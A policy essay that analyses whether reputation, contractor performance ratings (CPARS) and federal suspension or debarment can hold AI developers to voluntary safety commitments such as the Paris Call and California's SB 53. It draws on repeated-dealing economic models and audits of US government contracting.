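# Reputation and exclusion from public contracts as ways to hold AI developers to their safety promises

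## How reputation and exclusion could enforce a promise

Reputation and exclusion from public contracts are two ways to make a company keep a promise that no court will enforce. A firm that breaks its word may lose customers, staff, investors or government work, and the prospect of that loss may persuade it to keep its word. AI developers have made many safety promises, most of which carry no legal penalty, so holding developers to them depends in good part on whether these substitutes work.

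A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. Many developers gather their commitments into a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework by December 2025. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly this example: if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, then the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

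The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent set of such promises. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement.

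The wording supports CeSIA's view. In the text posted as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and a developer that changed nothing could plausibly claim to comply. The published versions also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, while the Dutch page lists nine states and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version includes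 "verification" among the urgent priorities, and the Canadian one does not.

Some laws do apply to safety promises, but breaking most promises carries almost no legal penalty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident of that year. But California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing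 advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

That leaves three mechanisms. A track record is a history of whether a firm kept its promises, in a form that later buyers or partners can use. Exclusion is any official bar on a firm receiving public contracts. A reputational penalty is the loss a firm suffers because others trust it less, apart from any fines, damages or repair costs. The three overlap in practice, since a well-kept track record makes it easier for officials to justify excluding a firm and for customers to decide to leave it.

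### The repeated-dealing model

Economists have a standard account of how a promise can hold without a court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no third party enforces contracts and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers cannot tell before paying whether a product is as good as the seller claims, so the seller can charge for high quality and deliver something cheaper to make. Only the prospect of losing repeat customers deters it.

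A simplified version needs four quantities:

1. The firm gains g, once, by breaking its promise.
2. Others find out with probability p.
3. If they do, the firm loses L in every later period, starting with the next one.
4. The firm cares less about later losses. A loss one period away counts for a fraction d of its size, a loss two periods away for d², and so on.

The later losses add up to L × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals L × d/(1 − d). A firm that cares only about money keeps its promise only if

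g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

Suppose that breaking the promise is worth 100 and that discovery costs the firm 20 per period. With d = 0.9 the fraction d/(1 − d) is 9, so certain detection means a loss of 180 and the promise holds. The result is sensitive to every term, as these variations show:

| What the firm expects | p | d | Expected loss | Promise worth 100 to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate detection | 1 | 0.9 | 180 | Holds |
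| Even odds of detection | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 | Fails |
| Certain detection, less weight on the future | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | Fails |
| Certain detection, but six periods late | 1 | 0.9 | 96 | Fails |
| Certain detection, but customers forgive after seven periods | 1 | 0.9 | 94 | Fails |

If d is 0.9, the promise holds only if detection is at least 56% likely. If detection is certain, d must be at least 0.83. Neither threshold is very demanding, but a real firm may fall below both.

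L comes from the profit a firm expects to keep earning if buyers trust it. Klein and Leffler's main finding was that perfect communication among buyers is not enough to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price of a good product down to its cost, a firm earns nothing extra from being trusted, so it has nothing to lose and will cheat. Buyers have to keep paying more than the product costs to make, so that the firm has an income to protect.

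Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, described this margin as the seller's return on building a good reputation. The algebra is short in an earlier version, the working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Let c be the cost of the good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that the seller could legally pass off as good, and r the interest rate per period. The seller stays honest only if the price is at least c + r × (c − c₀). If the good product costs 100, the worst costs 60 and the interest rate is 10%, the price must be at least 104. If half of all quality cuts escape notice, the effect in Shapiro's formula is the same as doubling the interest rate, and the price must be at least 108. If nine cuts in ten escape notice, it must be at least 140.

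Legal minimum standards have the opposite effect. If the law raises the minimum so that the worst legal product costs 80 to make, the required price in the first case falls from 104 to 102, because a firm gains less by cheating. Reputation and regulation therefore complement each other in this model, and a modest legal minimum for AI safety would make promises above that minimum cheaper to sustain. In a survey of research on incomplete contracts, MacLeod likewise found that repeat purchase is generally not the most efficient way to enforce such contracts, and that better law can often increase total output.

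AI safety fits this model awkwardly in one respect, because the buyer in Klein and Leffler's market is the person who gets the bad product. A company that pays for an AI coding assistant gets the same assistant whether or not the developer skipped testing if it would help with biological weapons. Most of the added risk falls on strangers, so the customer has little selfish reason to leave, and L may be small even when everyone knows about the breach.

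### Why a race weakens the threat

The discount d reflects both the firm's impatience and its estimate of the chance that the next period will be much like this one, with the same customers to keep or lose. Suppose a firm values next period's money at 95% of today's and sees a 95% chance that the market will still be open. Its d is about 0.9. If it comes to think that a rival may soon take a lead no one can close, and lowers its estimate of that chance to 84%, d drops to about 0.8 and the promise in the example fails. A good reputation is worth little to a company that expects to lose such a race, and the winner might not need one, since its customers would have nowhere else to go.

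Racing also raises g. A developer that keeps a promise to delay a release until testing is complete gives up much more when three competitors are about to launch than when none is close. This competitive pressure probably leads developers to underinvest in safety, a point that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) takes from a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues.

Expected growth makes a promise easier to enforce, which counters the effect of racing. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm whose sales buyers expect to grow has more to lose from cheating than a firm of the same size with flat sales, and so needs a smaller margin to stay honest. In the failing case with d = 0.8, if the loss starts at 20 and grows by 5% each period, the total is exactly 100 and the promise just holds. AI developers have grown much faster than most firms. Whether this outweighs the effect of racing depends on whether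 they expect to keep growing after a breach or expect the market to settle first, which the model does not determine.

A more recent model, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds users who decide how often to check on developers. It simulates repeated dealings between developers, who can build safe or unsafe systems, and these users, and it defines trust as checking less often. When every user adopts the technology without checking, a developer does better with a safe system only if the official penalty for an unsafe one exceeds the extra cost of safety. Users who check and then leave if the system is unsafe add a second penalty, the loss of all later sales. But checking is expensive, and it seems wasteful once most systems are safe.

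The simulations settled into one of three patterns: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that nearly everybody uses, and safe systems in wide use. Safe systems came into wide use only when penalties exceeded the cost of safety and users could still afford to check occasionally. This result comes from a model and uses no data on real companies, but it weakens the case that user trust could enforce safety promises without official sanctions.

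### Exclusion

For exclusion, the expected cost to the firm is

probability of detection × probability that the government acts × value of contracts lost

where the value is the profit the firm would have made on those contracts. In the United States the bar can be a suspension during an investigation, a debarment for a fixed term or a national-security designation, each with its own legal basis.

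Excluding a firm from public contracts requires an official to open a case and carry it through, often against the wishes of colleagues who use the product, whereas a private customer can leave without asking anyone. The more a government buys from a firm, the more the firm stands to lose from exclusion, but the harder it becomes for the government to do without its products.

Suppose two suppliers each have a 50% chance of being caught if they break a promise. The small one earns 150 from government work, and officials would exclude it with 80% probability if they caught it, so its expected cost is 60. The large one earns 600, but officials depend on it and would exclude it with only 10% probability, so its expected cost is 30. The large supplier faces half the deterrent even though it has four times as much at stake. It is too big to debar, because the government depends on it so heavily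 that nobody believes the threat of exclusion.

Governments exclude firms for many reasons, and the threat of exclusion deters a breach only to the extent that breaking a promise makes exclusion more likely than keeping it would. If officials are as likely to bar a firm for a political quarrel as for a broken safety commitment, exclusion costs the firm a lot of revenue but does not enforce the promise. If officials dislike the promise itself, they may exclude a firm for keeping it. Customers and staff may also punish a developer for caution as readily as for recklessness.

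### What has to be true for either to work

Each term in the two formulas stands for something that may be missing in practice. Five conditions follow.

1. *The promise is precise enough to be broken.* If nobody can say what would count as a breach, detection is impossible however much outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of that year sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions.
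2. *Outsiders can observe the conduct.* A developer's release dates are public. Its internal tests, its security against theft and whatever switch it has for shutting down a training run are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks remain limited, partly because developers disclose little and no standard external audit exists.
3. *Somebody cares enough to act.* This can be a customer, an employee, an investor or a contracting officer, but it has to be someone whose departure costs the firm money or people it needs.
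4. *The buyer has alternatives.* A customer who depends on one developer's model cannot credibly threaten to leave, and neither can a ministry. If every rival has broken a similar promise, switching punishes nobody.
5. *The harm does not come before the penalty.* A threat of lost business works only if there is later business to lose.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reached something close to the first two after trying to score companies on promises made in 2023. They recommended that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and require companies to report publicly on what they did. They also pointed out that a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. Outsiders cannot distinguish that company from one that did nothing, so secrecy weakens both the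 reward for keeping a promise and the penalty for breaking it.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet for catastrophic risks. Klein and Leffler considered a firm whose buyers know the date of its last sale. The firm will cheat in that last period, since it has no future sales to protect. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the period before it becomes the last one that matters. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, until no high-quality trade is left. If nobody knows the date, the promise can hold, because the firm may always have future sales to protect.

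The threat of punishment can fail even if the developer does not know exactly when it will end. Suppose the developer believes that customers and governments will be able to punish it for only three more periods, after which some system will be so capable that its owner no longer needs their goodwill. With L = 20, d = 0.9 and certain detection, the expected loss from breaking the promise is then about 49, less than the gain of 100. The problem is worse if the breach itself could cause a disaster. A company can lose at most everything it has, and a large enough disaster would harm other people by far more than that. It could also destroy the customers and institutions that were supposed to punish the developer. The developer would suffer too, which gives it some reason to be careful, but only in proportion to its own share of the harm.

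Reputation and exclusion can therefore help against catastrophic risk only if people penalize a developer for an earlier breach, such as skipping a test, leaving out a safeguard or not publishing a report. That is a lot to ask, because the breach has not yet hurt anyone and may never do so.

### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting

A developer that finds a promise inconvenient does not have to break it. A company might promise to have outsiders test every new model before release, then want to launch one next week with the tests unfinished.

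A company that has promised outside tests before launching a new model can break the promise by launching without them. It can reinterpret the promise by describing the launch as an update to an old model, which moves the dispute from what the company did to what "new" means. Or it can rewrite the promise by publishing a revised policy that promises outside tests only for "major" models, then launch days later in full compliance.

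Plain breach, reinterpretation and rewriting look very different in the formula. A plain breach is often hard to detect, but once detected it is easy to explain to a customer or a contracting officer. With reinterpretation, the facts may be public from the start, and the company escapes a penalty because its audience cannot agree that anything went wrong. Rewriting is the most visible, since the company announces it, and may bring the smallest penalty, because the company never violated the text in force at the time. Rewriting can also be proper, because knowledge about AI risks changes quickly and a company that could never revise its tests would end up running bad ones. All twelve policies that METR reviewed allow for revision, so a reader has to check what changed and when, and especially whether the company weakened a requirement shortly before it would have applied.

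A statute that binds a developer to its own framework, as California's does, helps deter the developer from breaking the framework but does much less to deter it from rewriting it. The statute may even give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less in the first place.

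## Performance ratings of US government contractors

US agencies have shared ratings of their suppliers since 2002, and officials are supposed to consult them before awarding new work. The ratings are now kept in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). In fiscal 2007 federal agencies committed over $456 billion to more than 160,000 contractors, according to *Federal Contractors* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. A supplier that performs badly could therefore lose a lot of business, if officials record the poor performance and later buyers act on it.

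### How a contract gets its grades

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Performance Information* (2026), part of the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. They work as follows:

1. *The agency names the raters.* These are usually program managers, contracting officers or their representatives, with advice from technical staff, quality inspectors and the people who use the product. If the agency's procedures name nobody, the job falls to the contracting officer.
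2. *The raters evaluate the work* at least once a year and again when it ends. They grade quality, schedule, cost control, business relations and, where the contract requires a plan for it, the use of small subcontractors. An "other" category takes in matters such as unpaid taxes and failures to report. Cost control drops out for most fixed-price contracts. Every grade needs a written narrative.
3. *The contractor responds.* It has 14 calendar days to comment, rebut the evaluation or add information.
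4. *An official above the contracting officer reviews any disagreement.* The agency has the last word, and the contractor's response stays on file.
5. *Other agencies get access* no later than 14 days after the contractor receives notice, even if the review is unfinished. They can use the evaluation for three years after the contract ends, or six for construction and architect-engineer work.

As of early 2023, most contracts above $250,000 required an evaluation, and agencies completed about 120,000 evaluations a year, according to *CPARS Ratings and Trends (2023)* by HigherGov, a company that sells data on government contracts. Agencies once used several systems with different scales. In 2013, the Obama administration standardized the rating areas and required all agencies to use CPARS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*.

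The five grades have these definitions, slightly simplified:

| Grade | Performance | What the rater should show |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Meets the contract and exceeds many requirements | Several significant benefits to the government, or one very large one |
| Very Good | Meets the contract and exceeds some requirements | One significant benefit |
| Satisfactory | Meets the contract | Only minor problems, or major ones that the contractor fixed without affecting the contract |
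| Marginal | Misses some requirements, with a serious problem still open | A significant event, its effect on the government, and a formal notice of the deficiency |
| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements, with timely recovery unlikely | Several such events, or one very grave one, and the formal notices |

A rating of "Satisfactory" takes the least evidence to justify, and the rules forbid a lower rating merely because a contractor did no more than the contract required. An official who is short of time therefore has good reason to choose "Satisfactory".

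An agency holding a negotiated competition must consider the bidders' past performance unless the contracting officer records why that would be inappropriate. The agency decides how important past performance is relative to price and technical approach, and must tell bidders this in advance. Evaluators also consider how recent the earlier work was and how closely it resembles the new job.

Only government staff and the contractor can see the evaluations while they remain in use. A firm can therefore lose government work because of a poor CPARS grade, but private customers, staff and investors have nothing to react to. The government does publish terminations for default, where it ends a contract because the supplier failed to perform.

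### Missing reports and thin ones

For years agencies did not complete most of the required evaluations. GAO estimated that 22,904 contracts at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, NASA and the Energy Department required an evaluation in fiscal 2007, and it found 7,007 evaluations, or 31%. The rate had been the same a year earlier. It ranged from 13% at Homeland Security, which disputed the figures, to 47% in the Air Force. The true rate may have been lower, because GAO's estimate of the number required left out many individual orders placed under larger contracts.

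The reports that did exist often gave later buyers little useful information. GAO cited a 2008 review by the Defense Department's inspector general of contracts worth more than $5 million. The reports for 82% of the contracts lacked a narrative detailed enough to justify the grades, and 68% of the contracts had overdue reports.

Nine years later, the department's auditors found that officials were preparing more of the required evaluations, but that the quality had not improved much. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) covers visits to 18 offices and 1,264 contracts worth $168.2 billion. Officials had generally prepared the evaluations they owed, but of the 238 that the auditors read, dating from May 2013 to May 2016, 200 (84%) broke the rules. Some narratives were too thin to support the grades, some raters skipped required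 areas, and others barely described the work. Officials had also finished 83 of the 238 late, by an average of 73 days. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so 84% is not an estimate for the whole department. But they traced part of the problem to training and software, which would affect other offices too. CPARS did not require raters to write a narrative, and officials approved a fix only in April 2017.

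A backlog remained some years later. HigherGov counted 49,638 overdue evaluations at the end of fiscal 2022, about five months of the government's normal output. Many dated from earlier years, and some may never be finished.

*Determining the Value of Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS) Narratives* (Black, Henley and Clute, 2014) draws on an analysis of 715 Army reports on service contracts and interviews with contracting staff. The staff thought CPARS was often still not reliable or comprehensive enough, but they had a higher opinion of the reports on unsuccessful contracts. This may be because raters collect evidence mainly when they expect a dispute.

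### Compression, not steady inflation

HigherGov calculated that fewer than 2% of contractors received a low grade (Marginal or Unsatisfactory) in each year since 2015. The official statistics are running totals since the system began, so the company subtracted each year's total from the next to get annual numbers. This method probably counts late reports in the year they were filed, which makes the trend slightly less precise but is very unlikely to have missed a large number of low grades.

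Nearly all ratings are bunched in a few favourable grades, a pattern better described as rating compression than as inflation, the term critics often use. Inflation suggests that grades rise year after year, but Exceptional and Very Good grades became less common for over a decade, until the decline slowed or reversed in many rating areas in fiscal 2021 and 2022. By then more than half of the grades in many areas were Satisfactory, the third-highest grade. Almost no contractors fell below it. Critics may still be right in the narrower sense that individual grades are higher than the work deserved.

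HigherGov attributes the turn in 2021 to a change in how agencies choose suppliers. New rules limited contests in which the cheapest acceptable bid wins, first at the Defense Department in fiscal 2020 and then at civilian agencies. An agency that pays for quality is more likely to get a contractor that exceeds the requirements. The timing fits this explanation, but HigherGov's only evidence for it was a correlation.

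The upper grades can still help a buyer tell a competent firm from an excellent one, but officials have to use the lower grades to punish a breach. Low grades may be scarce because few contractors perform badly or because raters seldom mark down those that do. Suppose that raters never give a low grade to a contractor that performed adequately. Then 2% of contractors get low grades if 10% perform badly and raters mark down one in five of them, or if only 2% perform badly and raters mark down every one. A clean record proves adequate work in the second case, but in the first it only lowers the chance that a firm is bad from 10% to about 8%, which hardly helps a buyer.

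The benign explanation is plausible because a contractor has to win a competition, and officials have to judge it a responsible supplier, before any work starts. This presumably screens out many poor firms. The rating definitions also allow a firm that had a major problem to earn a Satisfactory if it recovered without affecting the contract.

But some firms with very bad histories have passed the screening. GAO described a $280 million Army munitions contract that went to a company after the government had terminated several of its earlier contracts for default. The contracting officer said that this history would have counted in the decision if it had been available. The company then defaulted on the new contract too. In Iraq, at least eight contractors received new work after the government had terminated one or more of their projects for default. These cases don't show how often the screening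 failed. Comparing grades with delivery dates, test results or audits of the same contracts would be more informative than another count of grades.

### Why raters avoid low grades

What raters themselves report points towards leniency. Hawkins (2014), in *The Efficacy of the Government’s Use of Past Performance Information*, interviewed seven program managers and one contracting officer, all personal contacts in a single military service. Eight interviews can suggest causes but cannot measure how common they are. All seven informants who discussed accuracy thought that evaluations were inaccurate too often, and they gave several reasons:

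- *Fear of a dispute.* One informant described heavy pressure from contractors over wording. Officials likewise told GAO of a tendency to "water down" assessments when they expected a contractor to contest them. A contractor that fails to change a grade through its comments can file a formal claim and then appeal to a board or court. This fear can also improve the record. One division insisted on specific examples for every grade so that it could defend them.
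- *Workload and turnover.* An evaluation took nearly two weeks of staff time on average. One informant, who had just taken over a program and barely knew the contractor's work, more or less let the contractor write its own evaluation.
- *Thin documentation.* Raters often lacked facts because nobody had watched the work closely. In one case a team was disappointed with a contractor but felt unable to mark it down, since the contract set no standard for that part of the job.
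- *The agency's own share in the failure.* If the government changed its requirements or gave poor support, raters hesitated to blame the contractor. Over half of the contracting managers GAO met said that raters had trouble separating the two.
- *Concern for the contractor's future.* Some raters thought it unfair to give a firm a low grade for a single failure, because the grade might cost it later government business.

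Raters' concern for the contractor's future is a problem for the repeated-dealing model, which treats the probability of detection p and the loss L as independent. If raters record fewer breaches because the consequences are severe, raising L lowers p. A rule that doubled the loss from a bad grade but made raters half as willing to give one would not change the deterrent.

Dependence on a supplier seems to make some raters reluctant to criticize it and others more willing to threaten it. GAO heard that fear of damaging relations with a contractor influenced assessments, particularly where few firms could provide the product. Some of Hawkins's informants described raters threatening contractors with low grades, most often where the government was locked in and had little other leverage. Such a threat may well improve the work, but if it does, the poor performance never reaches the record.

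### Effects on awards and on conduct

A low rating hurts a contractor only if it changes who wins later contracts. Past performance was a factor in all 62 solicitations that GAO reviewed, and in 38% it ranked first or tied for first among the non-price factors. Yet over 60% of the contracting officers GAO interviewed said past performance rarely or never decided an award. Many preferred technical approach or price, which they considered more objective. GAO did not choose a representative sample, but Hawkins heard much the same from six informants. Four thought ratings had little or no influence on awards, one thought they had some, and one thought they had a great deal.

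CPARS ratings may now count for more in contract awards than they did then. HigherGov found that public solicitations mention CPARS much more often than they used to, although a mention does not show that the ratings affected who won the contract.

Even so, four of the six informants who addressed the question told Hawkins that evaluations motivate contractors, and only one disagreed. These informants write the evaluations, and they may overrate their own influence. But a contractor cannot know which award will depend on its record, and even a small chance of losing a large contract is worth some effort to avoid. Firms also use good ratings to attract partners, and companies that want to buy a contractor often ask to see its ratings.

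GAO's clearest example of a contractor changing its conduct because of its performance record came from officials at one Air Force location. An incumbent contractor lost a follow-on contract worth over $1 billion, primarily because it had performed poorly on the previous one. It then changed its management and procedures to do better on future work. But the buyer had seen the poor performance first-hand, so the case is better evidence that contractors respond to the threat of losing a repeat customer than that they respond to ratings in a database used by buyers who don't know them.

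### The proposal to record only failures

In 2025 both houses of Congress tried to replace the Defense Department's graded evaluations of contractors with a list of things that went wrong, through their bills for the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House version (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*). Contracting officers would have recorded only negative events with a material impact on the contract or on government interests, within 30 days of verifying them. Contractors could have seen their scores and the data behind them, and challenged individual events.

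*2026 NDAA*, an account of the two bills on the law blog SmallGovCon, lists the events that officers would have had to report, including defective products, late deliveries, defective pricing, false claims, breaches of safety rules and serious cybersecurity failures. Software would have calculated a score from these entries, adjusted for the number and value of the firm's contracts. A firm with ten late deliveries in 1,000 contracts (1%) would presumably have scored better than one with two in 20 (10%).

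This would have removed some causes of compression. Officers can more easily defend a statement that a delivery came 40 days late than a judgment that a firm's management was Marginal, and they would no longer have had to write up work that went well. But someone would still have had to enter each event and decide whether its impact was material, so officers would have feared disputes over entries instead of grades. An empty file could have meant either that the work was good or that the officer had recorded nothing, which is a serious ambiguity in a system with a history of missing reports. And because the score would have been adjusted for volume, one disastrous breach might hardly have changed the score of a firm with thousands of contracts, unless the formula gave it a very large weight.

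The House passed its bill on 10 September 2025 and the Senate passed its own on 9 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Congress dropped the proposal before President Trump signed the final act on 18 December, as the law firm PilieroMazza noted in its summary. Several trade publications suggest otherwise. iQuasar's *Upcoming DoD CPARS Changes* (2025), published four days after the signing, still called the overhaul highly likely to become law, and USFCR's *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation* treats it as a requirement of the act.

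Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defence bill by early November 2026, when Federal News Network published *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government*, so the idea could return.

Agencies have changed some of the rules as part of a general rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a revised text on 3 November 2025. Koses (2025) explained in the memo announcing it, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42*, that officials may now use performance information throughout the purchasing process, not only when choosing suppliers. Raters must also document some points that the old text only recommended documenting. The new definition of performance information still includes "the ratings and supporting narratives", so this is not the negative-only system. The Defense Department has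 used the revised text since 16 March 2026, under its *Class Deviation*. Formal rulemaking for the wider rewrite began in June 2026 with no date for final rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley.

### What a rating of AI suppliers would capture

Under existing rules, an agency that buys an AI system directly, at a price above the threshold, generally has to rate the supplier. The rating would help agencies choose suppliers by recording whether the system did what the contract required, whether it arrived on time, and how the company handled problems. Failure to meet any security standards or incident-reporting requirements in the contract could lower the rating.

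Very little of a contractor's performance rating concerns safety commitments. Suppose a developer publicly promises that outsiders will test every new model for dangerous capabilities, then skips the tests for a model that an agency uses to summarize documents. If the summaries are accurate and the contract does not mention the tests, the developer has met every requirement, and an honest rater could rate its performance Exceptional.

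The regulation's definition of past performance does include a contractor's "integrity and business ethics", and a rater might argue that this covers a broken public promise. But raters are not required to grade ethics separately, and no official has a duty to check what a supplier promised to anyone other than the government. The developer would probably dispute such a comment, and Hawkins's informants felt unable to mark a firm down even for poor work when the contract set no standard. Debarment officials can consider a firm's conduct more broadly, but through a separate process.

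Some developers might get no rating. CPARS covers the company that holds the contract, and when GAO did its audit, Defense Department guidance prohibited assessments of subcontractors. If an agency gets a model through a cloud provider or a systems integrator under similar rules, its evaluation covers that company and not the developer. An evaluation might also have little relevance to a developer's current model, because the developer may replace its model several times in the year that the evaluation covers. Finally, only a few companies can supply the most capable models, and GAO's officials thought that fear of damaging relations was most likely to influence a rating when there were few suppliers.

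The fiscal 2026 act could widen the evidence somewhat. PilieroMazza notes that it gives the Defense Department a year to issue guidance on when to accept commercial work as past performance and how to validate references from outside government. This would help AI companies with many private customers and little federal history. But those customers would mostly report whether the product worked, not whether the developer ran its tests. Outside groups that publish scorecards of AI companies do look at public promises, but contracting officers have no duty to read the scorecards.

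An agency could close part of the gap by writing the promise into the contract. It might require the developer to follow its safety framework as written on the day of signing, so that a later rewrite would not loosen the obligation. Skipping a test would then breach the contract, and a rater could mark the developer down for it. The rater would still have to obtain the test records, and an office that only wants accurate summaries has no other reason to request them.

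## Suspension and debarment of large contractors

A suspension or debarment keeps a contractor out of nearly all competitions for contracts at every federal agency, often for years, while a poor performance rating only makes it less likely to win the next one. US officials debarred about a thousand people and organisations in fiscal 2023, but they seldom exclude the largest contractors.

### What the law allows

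The rules are in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Each agency has a suspending and debarring official, who can impose two kinds of bar:

| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protects the government at once, while an investigation or legal case is pending | Protects the government for a fixed period after the official has decided the case |
| Evidence needed | "Adequate evidence", which an indictment satisfies | A preponderance of the evidence, or a conviction or civil judgment |
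| Usual length | Up to 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks, unless legal proceedings have begun | Generally no more than three years, taking account of any time already spent suspended |

Adequate evidence means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. Preponderance means that it's more likely than not to have happened. The causes for suspension and debarment are mostly the same: fraud or other crimes connected with public contracts, bid-rigging, bribery, false statements, tax offences, and a few specific violations such as falsely labelling goods "Made in America". An official can also debar a firm for a serious breach of a government contract, including a history of poor performance.

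A notice of proposed debarment immediately bars the firm from new contracts, before the official decides whether to debar it. The firm then has 30 days to respond. If no court has ruled on the matter and the firm raises a genuine dispute about important facts, it can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses.

Two provisions limit the effect of exclusion. First, agencies may let existing contracts run, although they generally cannot add work, exercise options to extend a contract or place orders above a guaranteed minimum. A one-year suspension might barely affect a shipbuilder with a ten-year contract, while a firm that relies on short orders would lose business within weeks. Second, the head of any agency, or in some cases a deputy, can keep dealing with an excluded firm by stating "compelling reasons" in writing. The agency that depends most on a supplier has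 the most reason to do this, so a waiver is most likely where exclusion would cost the supplier most.

The official does not have to exclude a firm even when a cause is proven. The legal test is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the firm now. Once a cause exists, the firm has to show that it is presently responsible. The regulation lists factors to consider, such as whether the firm reported the misconduct itself, disciplined those responsible, paid what it owed and put new controls in place. A company with a terrible record can therefore pass if its reforms are convincing, and a smaller offence can still lead to exclusion if the company denies that anything went wrong.

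Officials may exclude a firm only to protect the government, and "not for purposes of punishment". This makes sense for a purchasing rule, but it limits deterrence because exclusion doesn't have to cost a company as much as it gained by breaking a promise. A company that reforms quickly may become eligible for contracts again after losing much less than it gained.

The rule against punishment also protects firms from political retaliation, at least on paper. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, days after they published a report on climate science. An official who excluded an organisation because of its scientific findings would struggle to justify the exclusion as protection rather than punishment. Suspension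 and debarment cases normally start inside an agency, usually with a referral from investigators or contracting staff.

### Whether a broken promise could be a cause

Breaking a voluntary safety commitment could be a cause for exclusion, but the regulation does not mention such promises, so an official would need one of these routes:

1. *The contract.* If an agency has written the promise into a contract, willfully ignoring it can justify debarment. This is the most straightforward route, and it no longer involves a purely voluntary promise.
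2. *A court case.* A conviction or civil judgment for making false statements is a listed cause, and so is one for any other offence showing a serious lack of business integrity or honesty. "Civil judgment" includes a settlement that creates civil liability for the wrongful acts. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company misled the public about safety, might therefore give federal officials a cause if the state wins or the company settles on such terms.
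3. *The catch-all.* An official can debar a firm for any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects present responsibility. This needs no court case, only a preponderance of the evidence.

If a developer skipped the outside tests it had promised and told its government customers that they took place, an official could reasonably conclude that the company's word is unreliable. The catch-all ground for exclusion seems broad enough to cover this. The case would be much weaker if the developer had said nothing to the government and merely missed a vague public target, and close to hopeless if it had openly rewritten the promise first.

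Even in the strong case, the developer could respond by commissioning the missing tests, dismissing the manager who skipped them, appointing an outside monitor and arguing that it is now responsible. That may be good for AI safety, since the tests get done. But other developers would learn that the consequences of skipping tests are little worse than those of doing them late.

### How many exclusions there are

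Small US firms are excluded far more often than large ones. David Robbins and Duc Nguyen, lawyers who once ran exclusion programmes at the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counted 258 exclusions at a group of major agencies in fiscal 2025. That was down from 415 the year before and the lowest in their ten-year series, according to *Suspension And Debarment*, a summary from Jenner & Block, the law firm where Robbins is a partner. Ward & Berry's *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* breaks the 258 down into 135 individuals, 78 firms and 45 "special entities", a leftover category in the government's database.

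As Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, explained, they take their figures from the public list that contracting officers must check before each award. They count each excluded person or company once, however many notices an agency has issued. This suits a reader who wants to know how many suppliers the government has shut out, but the method has several weaknesses:

- It leaves out some agencies. The main series has never included the Department of Homeland Security, where exclusions have risen slightly since fiscal 2023.
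- It depends on hand-cleaning. The authors removed duplicate entries at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Jenner & Block's *Suspension and Debarment* for fiscal 2023 corrects the previous year's total, which had omitted 96 Navy exclusions.
- One scandal can move the total. Exclusions from the "Fat Leonard" bribery case in the Navy accounted for as many as 50 actions in some past years and had apparently ended by 2025.
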